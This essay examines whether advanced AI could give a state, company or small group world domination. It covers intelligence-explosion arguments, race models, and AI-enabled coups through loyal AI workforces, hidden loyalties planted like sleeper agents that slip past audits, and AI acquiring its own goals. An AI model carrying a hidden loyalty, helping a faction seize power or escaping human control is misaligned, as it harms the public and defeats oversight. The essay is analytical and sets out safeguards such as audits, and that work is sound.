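# Seeking World Domination through Advanced AI, and Whether Cautious Rivals Can Catch Up

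## What it would mean to dominate the world through AI

World domination through artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that a government, a company or a small group of people used very capable AI systems to gain power that nobody else could resist. The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than its designers could design an even better machine, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the suggestion into a theory about world power. By 2026 defence analysts were taking the idea seriously. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for the US research organisation RAND, warns of an all-out race between states that expect the winner to enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Such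 a race would be dangerous even if that expectation were wrong.

### AGI, superintelligence and leads

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI on ten equally weighted mental abilities. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Those scores are now out of date, but the paper's caveat still matters. The test measures AI against one educated mind and does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. For questions of power, the important measure is how much programming, planning, weapons design and administration an actor can get done without hiring and persuading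 people to do it.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in practically every field. Some experts reserve the term for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity, as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) report in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Most arguments about domination concern superintelligence because the case is strongest there. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to build superintelligence, contrasts it with AI that spreads gradually through economies, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did. If AI spread that way, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

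AGI might be enough for some purposes, however. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his 2025 testimony for RAND to a US Senate subcommittee, Jim Mitre asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. The number of copies a developer can run depends on its compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. A developer trains a model once, but every copy it runs needs chips. Two developers with equally good models can therefore differ greatly in power if one can run a million copies and the other a thousand.

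The leader is the actor with the most capable AI, and any actor behind it is a follower. A lead can be measured in time or in capability, and the two are easy to confuse. When progress is slow, a follower six months behind is almost as capable as the leader. If AI began to speed up AI research, in what I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion, the same six months could separate an AI that matches a competent engineer from one that no engineer could match.

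### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The central term in the debate is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which a project has when it holds "a level of technological and other advantages" that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The words "and other" allow for money, territory, allies and armies alongside AI. The advantage is relative to what everyone else has. The EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today.

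An actor might use such an advantage to form what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. At a minimum, a singleton could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, and a singleton could contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that humanity or its successors would eventually form one. He also noted that when one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, its rivals can overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. None of these remedies would be available if a singleton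 went bad.

Neither definition specifies what the advantage would consist of. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions how intelligent the AI would have to be, whether destroying rivals' nuclear and AI arsenals would suffice, and whether mass persuasion could secure the advantage without violence. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses a narrower test, which is whether an actor has the unilateral ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance. The paper argues that such an actor would eventually dominate. This condition is easier to check than complete world domination, but it combines ability with willingness, which Bostrom had kept separate.

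### Being ahead, destroying, dominating and choosing to

Someone can have the best AI without having power over others, and much confusion in the debate comes from treating the two as the same. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her reading notes on Bostrom's chapter, argues that all the copies of one AI system might together outperform the rest of humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different customers control different copies. She adds that this is the usual outcome for new technologies. A company that sells its best model to everyone is in roughly that position.

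Even an actor that keeps its best AI to itself may not be far enough ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes AI progress as a series of capability levels. To dominate its competitors, an actor might need to be at level 30 while they are at level 15, whereas advocates of racing tend to assume that at some point a lead of one level is enough. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Brian Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, distinguishes five races, including building AGI, adopting AI across the economy and turning it into military power. A country could win the race to build AGI and still lose the others.

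Domination requires more than the power to destroy, which some states have had for decades. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that the United States and Russia could each destroy the planet with nuclear weapons. Neither country rules the planet, and each can retaliate with nuclear weapons after being hit first. This second-strike capability deters even an enemy with overwhelming superiority in conventional arms. To dominate, an actor has to survive whatever its victims can still do, stop them from recovering, and get them to obey.

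A state with such an advantage must also decide to use it. The closest historical case is the early Cold War, when the United States was for some years the only country with both atomic bombs and a practical means of delivering them. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower recoiled from the likely death toll: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." It is also doubtful that the United States could have dominated the world. In the discussion below Grace's notes, one reader pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have survived the loss of a few cities. The episode is therefore good evidence that a government may hold back, but we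 can infer little from it about what the United States could have achieved.

AI might weaken that restraint. Washington held back largely because so many people would have died, and a state that could disarm its rivals without killing anyone would not have that reason to hold back. Willingness also depends on who has the power. The blog post gives the example of a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few, which a terrorist group might accept but a democracy could not. This is why the definition includes political will. However, it is safer for a rival deciding how to respond to consider ability and will separately, because a government can change its mind or its leader in a day, much faster than a follower can catch up.

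### A week without networks

A state might have AI that can shut down every rival's computer networks for a week, but no means of governing those countries afterwards. Mitre described something close to this to the senators, a "splendid first cyber strike" that would completely disable the victim's ability to retaliate in kind. Such a state would be ahead in AI, or at least in its offensive use, and could do immense damage, but it is unclear whether it would dominate the world.

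The strike would not be enough on its own. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that cyberwar alone cannot achieve conquest or, in most cases, coercion. To turn an interruption of a country's communications into a lasting shift of power, the attacker usually needs soldiers, or some other force ready to move while the victim is down. Gartzke therefore expected cyberwar to favour states that were already strong. Threatening a cyberattack is also difficult, because to make the threat believable the attacker must reveal something about the weakness it intends to exploit, which the victim can then repair.

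Gartzke wrote long before today's AI, but his argument is about what an attacker gains from disruption, and more skilful hacking does not answer it by itself. It might be answered if the attacker's AI could also find new weaknesses faster than its victims could fix the old ones, because the attacker could then repeat the week of disruption whenever it liked and its threats would stay believable. Alternatively, the attacker might use the week to do something permanent, such as wrecking its rivals' AI data centres, so that the balance of power would stay changed after the networks recovered.

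A state that was able and willing to knock out rival AI projects repeatedly would meet the blog post's definition but lack the second of Bostrom's two powers, since it could not tax the countries whose projects it had disabled or redraw their borders. It would also have to worry about any nuclear forces that could still fire with the networks down. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. A prudent government might never launch the strike, because it would leave every other country alarmed and looking for allies.

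### Who might do it

Bostrom named a single state, an elite group and an individual as possible holders of a decisive technological advantage. A state is the obvious candidate, since it has an army, a territory and the legal power to take over companies. Allied states could also act together. However, a company might gain the advantage first, and a leader or faction inside a government or company might use its AI systems for their own ends. Control depends on who gives the AI its orders, and that group can be far smaller than the one that built it. Similarly, the Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, but the decision to use the bomb rested with one president.

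Different actors would also need different methods. A state can show its weapons and rely on the threat of using them, but a faction or a company generally has to prepare in secret because the government would otherwise stop it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* therefore considers how long the actor would need to control the AI for each possible route to power. A rogue employee might have a few hours, and the leaders of a military coup might have a few days.

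In all of these cases people stay in charge of the AI. Amadori and colleagues call the belief that the first to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else the "dominance doctrine". They contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", which holds that humanity will lose control of the AI and probably die out or lose all power over its future. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its operators will be able to control it. Mitre likewise lists AI that acts on its own as a separate security problem from weapons in the hands of a state. The distinction is useful but incomplete, because an actor that seizes power with an AI it cannot control does not hold that power itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises this objection to the whole strategy, arguing that advanced AI will probably have goals of its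 own.

As of December 2026, three US companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the strongest systems, and Chinese developers trail them. In his Council on Foreign Relations analysis *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal describes a world with two dominant countries. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters and China had about 15%. Segal also regards the leading companies as powers in their own right. Private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025.

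The US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a source of national power. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and China has a long-standing policy of moving civilian technology quickly into its armed forces. Relations between states and AI companies are less settled. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even as the US military was using Anthropic's Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal concludes that nobody has yet decided whether companies or the state should govern AI.

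Could any of these actors use AI to gain power that nobody else could resist? If so, could developers who accept delay or expense to make their systems safer prevent it by competing, even if they started late or had fallen behind?

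## The view that the first to build it could dominate everyone

People who answer yes to the first question usually start from AI research itself. If an actor's AI could do that research, they argue, its AI would improve faster than anyone else's until rivals could no longer defend themselves. Nick Bostrom made a version of this case in 2014, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave it its best-known recent form in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The argument has five premises:

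1. AI comes to do most or all of the work of AI research.
2. From then on, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest.
3. The gap between the leader and its followers widens.
4. A wide enough gap gives the leader better weapons, cyber operations, planning and industrial production than anyone else.
5. The leader can use these to disable its rivals before they respond.

Each premise depends on the one before it, so doubts accumulate. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a one-in-three chance, which would still be alarming. The premises also concern only what is possible. The LessWrong forum essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* separates them from the further claim that the United States should therefore build such AI before China does.

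### How an intelligence explosion would work

AI researchers think of a change to a model, write the code, train the model on large numbers of chips, and study the results to decide what to try next. If AI takes over some of this work, the next model arrives sooner, and because it is better at research than the last one, the model after that arrives even sooner. A developer with enough chips might also gain thousands of capable researchers on the day training ends, by running copies of the new model.

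Bostrom expressed the speed of this process as the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Beyond a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the AI itself supplies most of it, so the effort rises as the AI gets better. If recalcitrance stays the same, ability then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with ability, because researchers have used up the easy ideas, the two cancel out and ability grows only at a steady pace. For an explosion to happen, the AI's ability to do research must therefore grow faster than the difficulty of improving the AI.

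The same process might spread to hardware. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe AI that improves its own software, designs better chips and helps factories produce more of them. They also report a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even the best ideas must still go through procurement and production. This objection applies more strongly to hardware than to software, since a developer can install a better algorithm in an afternoon but needs years to build a chip factory.

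The second premise also depends on the crossover, the point at which a leader's own AI becomes the main source of its progress. Grace observed in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter that most of the improvement before that point comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A leader would start to pull away only once it reached the crossover.

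### How much AI research AI does today

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives some of the most detailed public figures on research by AI agents. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

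These numbers do not mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise, according to the news site Infobae (2026). People also supplied most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, though they described working out some ideas for November's GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the coding agent Codex. As long as people do a large part of the work, they limit how fast a project can go. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at the old pace, the project would still take half as long as before.

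The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and thought that AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. It saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

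Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when one includes other developers' models. OpenAI's measurements suggest a milder acceleration. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's internal version of a similar index, the models it tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates since late 2024. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) adds that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they consist of tidy tasks that a computer can mark. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than prominent fast-takeoff forecasts had predicted.

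AI now does part of AI research and has probably sped it up considerably at one leading company. People still decide what to work on, but that could change soon. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Even full automation would not give anyone a growing lead if every developer achieved it at about the same time. The leader would also have to keep its gains to itself, and there are signs that leading companies have begun to do so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this information risked "handing out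 a roadmap". He gave both safety and commercial reasons, but rivals go without the information in either case.

### Whether gradual progress would be enough

Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably leave one project far ahead, because no other project would have time to start its own takeoff. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects would probably advance together. In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a "soft takeoff", in which AI changed the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster.

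Kokotajlo thought that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have taken over the world, as if the Germany of 1939 had arrived in the world of 1910. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would give the same advantage. Technology companies often have leads of that length. They can also keep secrets for a year or two more easily than an entire economy can for thirty, and he saw no reason to expect spies to become ten times better because research had sped up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb.

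Readers disputed the history. One replied that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel and munitions in 1910 because the industry of the time could not have supplied it. The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States suffered a political defeat despite its enormous technological advantage. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that a project that refuses to sell its inventions earns less than its competitors, can buy less compute, and falls behind. Kokotajlo answered that investors or a government could support such a project for several years. Another reader suggested that a company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine. Christiano accepted that a major state might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

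None of them caught the mistake that later led Kokotajlo to call his own argument wrong. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. He compared two AI projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. If both projects keep all their discoveries secret, the leader likewise gets further ahead in ideas while its lead in time stays the same.

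In practice the leader also relies on discoveries that everyone can use, which speed up its rivals too. Kokotajlo supposed that these made up 90% of the leader's new ideas. Its lead in ideas would then grow slightly, but its lead in time would shrink dramatically, because the follower would need much less time to reach the leader's current level. His original argument had required the lead in time to last as progress sped up. If domination takes thirty years' worth of discoveries at the old pace, a project that starts three years ahead has to increase its lead in ideas tenfold, however fast everyone is moving.

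Kokotajlo's correction also limits the third premise. Amadori and colleagues describe the belief that once AI drives AI research, any gap in capability can only grow, and ever faster. Even if that is right, a follower could stay six months behind the whole time. The leader would then be about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" is therefore plausible only if capability grows very fast, which is the case he had in mind.

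Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion altogether. He guessed that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to gain a decisive advantage. One of his readers suggested that leads might also grow because spying and leaking depend on people and institutions, and so may not speed up as much as AI research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help a leader, but was unsure whether it would help enough. His revised position makes secrecy and the concentration of research more important than the speed of progress alone.

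### From better AI to disabled rivals

An actor with a large lead would still have to turn it into power over others. Amadori and colleagues list several ways to do this, including crippling cyberattacks like the one Mitre described, coordinated drone swarms, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. AI might also mass-produce weapons. Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every missile an enemy could fire. He claimed that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, but many strategists doubt this.

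He expected other militaries to become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", which would give a powerful rival a long time to respond. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests how a leader might shorten this dangerous period. Once its lead in AI was large enough, it could interfere with its rivals' AI development while building up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. Sabotage by software needs no new factories, so the leader could begin long before its new weapons were ready. This version of the fifth premise is stronger than one that relies on a single overwhelming attack, because the leader would at first have to disable only its rivals' AI projects. It would also have to avoid provoking a war in the meantime, and IAPS expects China to watch American AI development closely.

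### The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

Advocates of the dominance view often cite the Spanish conquests as proof that a small force with better technology can overpower an empire. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors that Amadori and colleagues quote, suggests that if only one country had superintelligence, its advantage might be as great as the Conquistadors' over the Aztecs. A reader of Grace's notes called the conquests an example of decisive strategic advantage because a few hundred men had twice defeated millions.

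Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Their ships let them reach an empire that could not strike back at Spain, and their steel weapons, armour, horses and guns let them survive battles against much larger armies. These advantages were not enough to win the war. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed a large part of its people, including the new emperor. When Cortés returned to besiege the city in 1521, most of his army were warriors from Tlaxcala and other peoples hostile to the Aztecs. He also had Spanish reinforcements, many of whom had first come from Cuba under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him.

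In Peru, technology and surprise explain more of the first victory. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men ambushed the emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, took him hostage and killed thousands of his followers, most of them unarmed. But an epidemic, probably of smallpox, seems to have killed an earlier emperor and helped set off a war of succession that Atahualpa had just won. Pizarro also found allies among peoples the Incas had conquered, and the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

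In the discussion below Grace's notes, Kokotajlo argued that these local allies do not invalidate the comparison. He wrote that an AI trying to take over the world would have human allies too, and might secretly advise one side in a war between human factions. People in control of a powerful AI could do the same. This is a good answer, but it makes the precedent depend on divisions among the victims as well as on superior technology. A leader in AI whose rivals were united and expected the threat would be in a much weaker position than Cortés.

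Disease is harder to fit into the comparison. The Spaniards did not plan the epidemics and could not control them, and the nearest equivalent today would be a deliberate biological attack. The two conquests are also a biased sample, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded. In 1528 Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and much the same technology as Cortés, and only four survived. Mexico and Peru show that a small force can conquer an empire under favourable conditions, but they give little support to the idea that better technology alone is enough.

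### Three outcomes without an agreement

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025), by the same four authors who described the dominance doctrine, works out what that doctrine would mean for relations between states. It assumes that no international arrangement prevents dangerous AI development, and concentrates on the case in which AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research. From then on, every strategically important capability depends on one factor, which is how good an actor's best AI is at AI research. No superpower can then safely let another reach superintelligence first, so they race to build it.

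If progress is easy to predict, or if the leader fails to hide its programme, the laggard will realise at some point that it is about to lose permanently. It then has one last chance to attack the leader's AI projects, and doing so starts a war between major powers. If nobody stops the leader in time, it builds superintelligence. It may then keep control and dominate the world permanently, or lose control, in which case humanity dies out or loses its power for good.

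Aschenbrenner hoped that the race could end in a bargain. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, and China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence. He expected China to agree because it would know that it could not win. In the Amadori model, however, a laggard has most reason to attack when it knows that it cannot win. China would have to prefer the bargain to a last attempt at sabotage, and trust a country that was about to become strong enough to break its word.

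Middle powers, countries with significant economic or military power that do not lead in AI, have little influence over this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding parts of the AI supply chain, but the authors expect the superpowers to build their own replacements within a few years. A middle power might ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, which the authors call the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower would have to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war, and then choose to respect its ally's independence even though nobody could force it to.

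The model reaches its three outcomes quickly because its assumptions largely determine them. If one factor drives every strategically important capability, a small lead in that factor can be decisive. In reality, a follower might steal the leader's methods, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. AI might also stall before it automates research. The authors say they cannot forecast that case in detail, though they still expect a risk of new weapons, mass manipulation and extreme concentrations of power. Amadori and colleagues point out that a state might win the race and still fail to maintain domestic stability.

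## The view that a few people could seize power and keep it

A country could win the race to superintelligence and then lose its own government to a handful of people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case that this could happen in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. The group might consist of military officers, a head of state with a few loyalists, or the executives of an AI company. At first they would need far less than a decisive strategic advantage, because they would have to overpower only one country's institutions. If that country led in AI, its new rulers might then dominate the rest of the world.

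### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The regular army would not fire on them, so they met almost no armed resistance. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to give him money. A general strike cut off the city's transport, gas and electricity, and Kapp gave up after four days.

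Davidson and his co-authors point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, which spreads some power through society under every form of government.

A coup does not need the support of most soldiers, however. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers do not want to fight their own comrades, so each tries to join the side he expects to win. A tenth of an army can therefore succeed if it convinces the rest that the coup has already succeeded. The others may all dislike the new regime, but finding out how many of their colleagues agree is dangerous.

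More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in established democracies, where soldiers expect one another to uphold the constitution. Those democracies are more vulnerable to elected leaders who gradually remove the limits on their own power, which political scientists call backsliding. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a democracy for decades in the twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Such leaders still need many supporters and an ideology that unites them.

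Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask what would happen if rulers no longer needed so many people. They assume AI far more capable than 2025's systems. It would outperform the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and could control robots that replace soldiers. The three risk factors they identify are AI workforces that are loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

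### AI workforces loyal to one leader

An army or a ministry that replaces people with AI has to decide whose orders the AI will follow. A head of state can argue, with some justification, that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots might therefore carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

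This means that the plotters of a military coup would no longer have to win over the troops. Davidson suggested that controlling 10% of the machines might be enough, provided that the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Military AI designed to stand aside whenever the law is unclear might therefore fail to stop a coup. When the German army stood aside during Kapp's coup attempt in 1920, officials and workers defeated him.

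An elected leader could use AI to replace officials who delay or refuse orders or leak information. Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use these powers selectively against opponents. Citizens might also lose economic influence. Rulers of oil-rich states often neglect their people because they do not depend on taxing them, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. A general strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

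Employees are the people most likely to notice that their chief executive is planning something illegal, and to tell others. If AI replaced most of them and obeyed only him, he could order weapons research or a robot factory with hardly any witnesses.

The law may not prevent any of this. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army obedient only to the president would clearly violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text forbids it. This uncertainty matters in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, the company is fighting in court against a demand that its models be available for "all lawful purposes". The government also proposed contract terms that would give it free rein over all the AI it buys. A military has ordinary reasons for not letting a supplier choose its missions,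 and none of this is evidence that anyone is planning a coup. But if the law does not forbid an automated army that obeys one leader, a contract that permits every lawful use offers little protection against such a leader.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users while secretly working for someone else. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", experimental models that conceal their real goals until they can act on them. In 2025, giving a prominent commercial model a hidden loyalty would still have been very difficult, because the work would have involved many skilled people and the deception would have been easy to discover. Davidson and his co-authors expect the task to become much easier once AI does the research. An executive could give the job to AI systems instead of engineers, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the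 models they design.

AI systems with hidden loyalties could let someone outside the chain of command carry out a military coup. The armed forces might inspect every weapon they buy and still miss these loyalties, because they could have entered the developer's research systems years earlier. Elected leaders need secrecy less, since they can demand loyal AI openly and claim that the law entitles them to it. They might still benefit if their opponents relied on AI advisers that secretly worked for the government. Hidden loyalties matter most to a company, because its executives have no legal claim to command an army.

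The executives would face serious obstacles. Davidson observed that someone might test a stored copy of the model five years later with better methods and discover what the executives had done. An automated army would consist of hundreds of different AI systems running different equipment. A loyalty planted in a general-purpose model would have to reach the specialised systems that control the weapons, and Davidson thought this might be impossible. The executives would also need to be confident that an AI able to deceive everyone else was not deceiving them.

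### Exclusive access to powerful capabilities

If everyone had equally good AI, people could use theirs to detect and resist a coup. The danger grows when a few people have much better AI than the rest, and Davidson and his co-authors give several reasons to expect this. Rising costs, faster AI research or a government takeover could reduce the number of leading developers. Inside each developer, fewer people might have access to the best models, because companies will restrict dangerous abilities and need fewer human researchers. Those restrictions may not apply to a chief executive or a head of state. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. One person might then be able to use more skilled labour than any government employs today.

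In a military coup, plotters with far better hacking abilities than anyone else might disable some automated forces and take over others. They might also trick officers into believing the coup had already succeeded, a belief that, according to Singh, decides the outcome. Deceiving officers would be easier if most of them relied on the same AI system for advice.

Backsliding usually involves a long struggle between a leader and the courts, the legislature and the opposition. A leader whose opponents lacked comparable AI would have an advantage at every stage, from campaigning to finding loopholes in the constitution. Davidson was less sure that this advantage would be enough on its own. He thought a head of state would mainly use such AI for advice on getting loyal systems into the government and the army.

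Until now, nobody could build a private army in secret, because doing so took too many people and too much time. A company with exclusive access to advanced AI might do it much faster and without human workers. In the paper's scenario, the company first becomes an industrial giant, with legal, profitable factories and general-purpose robots. Its chief executive uses them to make weapons only when the government tries to break up the company. Until then, regulators who looked only for weapons factories would have found nothing wrong.

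A company therefore has exclusive access by default but must hide the loyalty of its AI, while a head of state can demand loyalty openly but must first get control of the AI. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10% and called the number "very made up". He gave about a 40% chance that someone would attempt anything so extreme and about a 40% chance that it would work. Together these give 16%, and he wondered whether his estimate should be higher because either a company or the executive might try. The estimate reflects Davidson's judgment, and there is no record of similar cases to check it against.

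### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and his co-authors want rules that limit what AI will do for anyone, however senior. Developers already write "model specs", which describe how a model should behave, and train their models to follow them. Davidson's group would add to these specs that AI must obey the law and must refuse to help anyone give a model a hidden loyalty or get around a company's security. They also want governments to buy military AI from several independent developers and to ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. More tentatively, they suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

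These rules need enforcement. Independent auditors would search for hidden loyalties in the models, the training data and the code. Different teams would control different stages of development, and security would have to be strong enough to stop the company's own chief executive. The proposal also calls for many people to know what the best AI can do and to have access to it. Planning and strategy tools should generally be public. Developers should give hacking tools first to those who defend critical systems, and legislators from all major parties should learn about new military capabilities.

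A leader on the way to absolute power could try to abolish all of this. The authors reply that he could not do so alone, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. They also hope that today's leaders will support safeguards because none of them knows who would benefit from a coup. They cite a supplier's terms of service as one example of a rule that is hard to remove, since a government cannot change them by itself. The Pentagon dispute weakens that example, because the government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms but could designate the company a supply chain risk for insisting on them.

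Filan worried that AI that always obeyed the law would make countries too stable. He pointed out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. Davidson agreed that this was a problem. Once AI runs an army, its designers will have decided, perhaps without noticing, which side it takes if a state tries to secede. They can't solve this by having AI defer to a court or a committee, because its members could then stage a coup. Davidson suggested that AI might predict how judges would rule if they were acting in good faith, though that would leave a great deal of power with whoever taught it what good faith means.

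### Competition, the state and the events of 2026

If several companies have equally good AI, none of them has exclusive access to it. Davidson thinks that even two independent developers would reduce the risk considerably, because each could check the other's models for hidden loyalties. One company's AI might control a military robot while another's could shut it down. But competition between companies would not stop a head of state who could put pressure on all of them.

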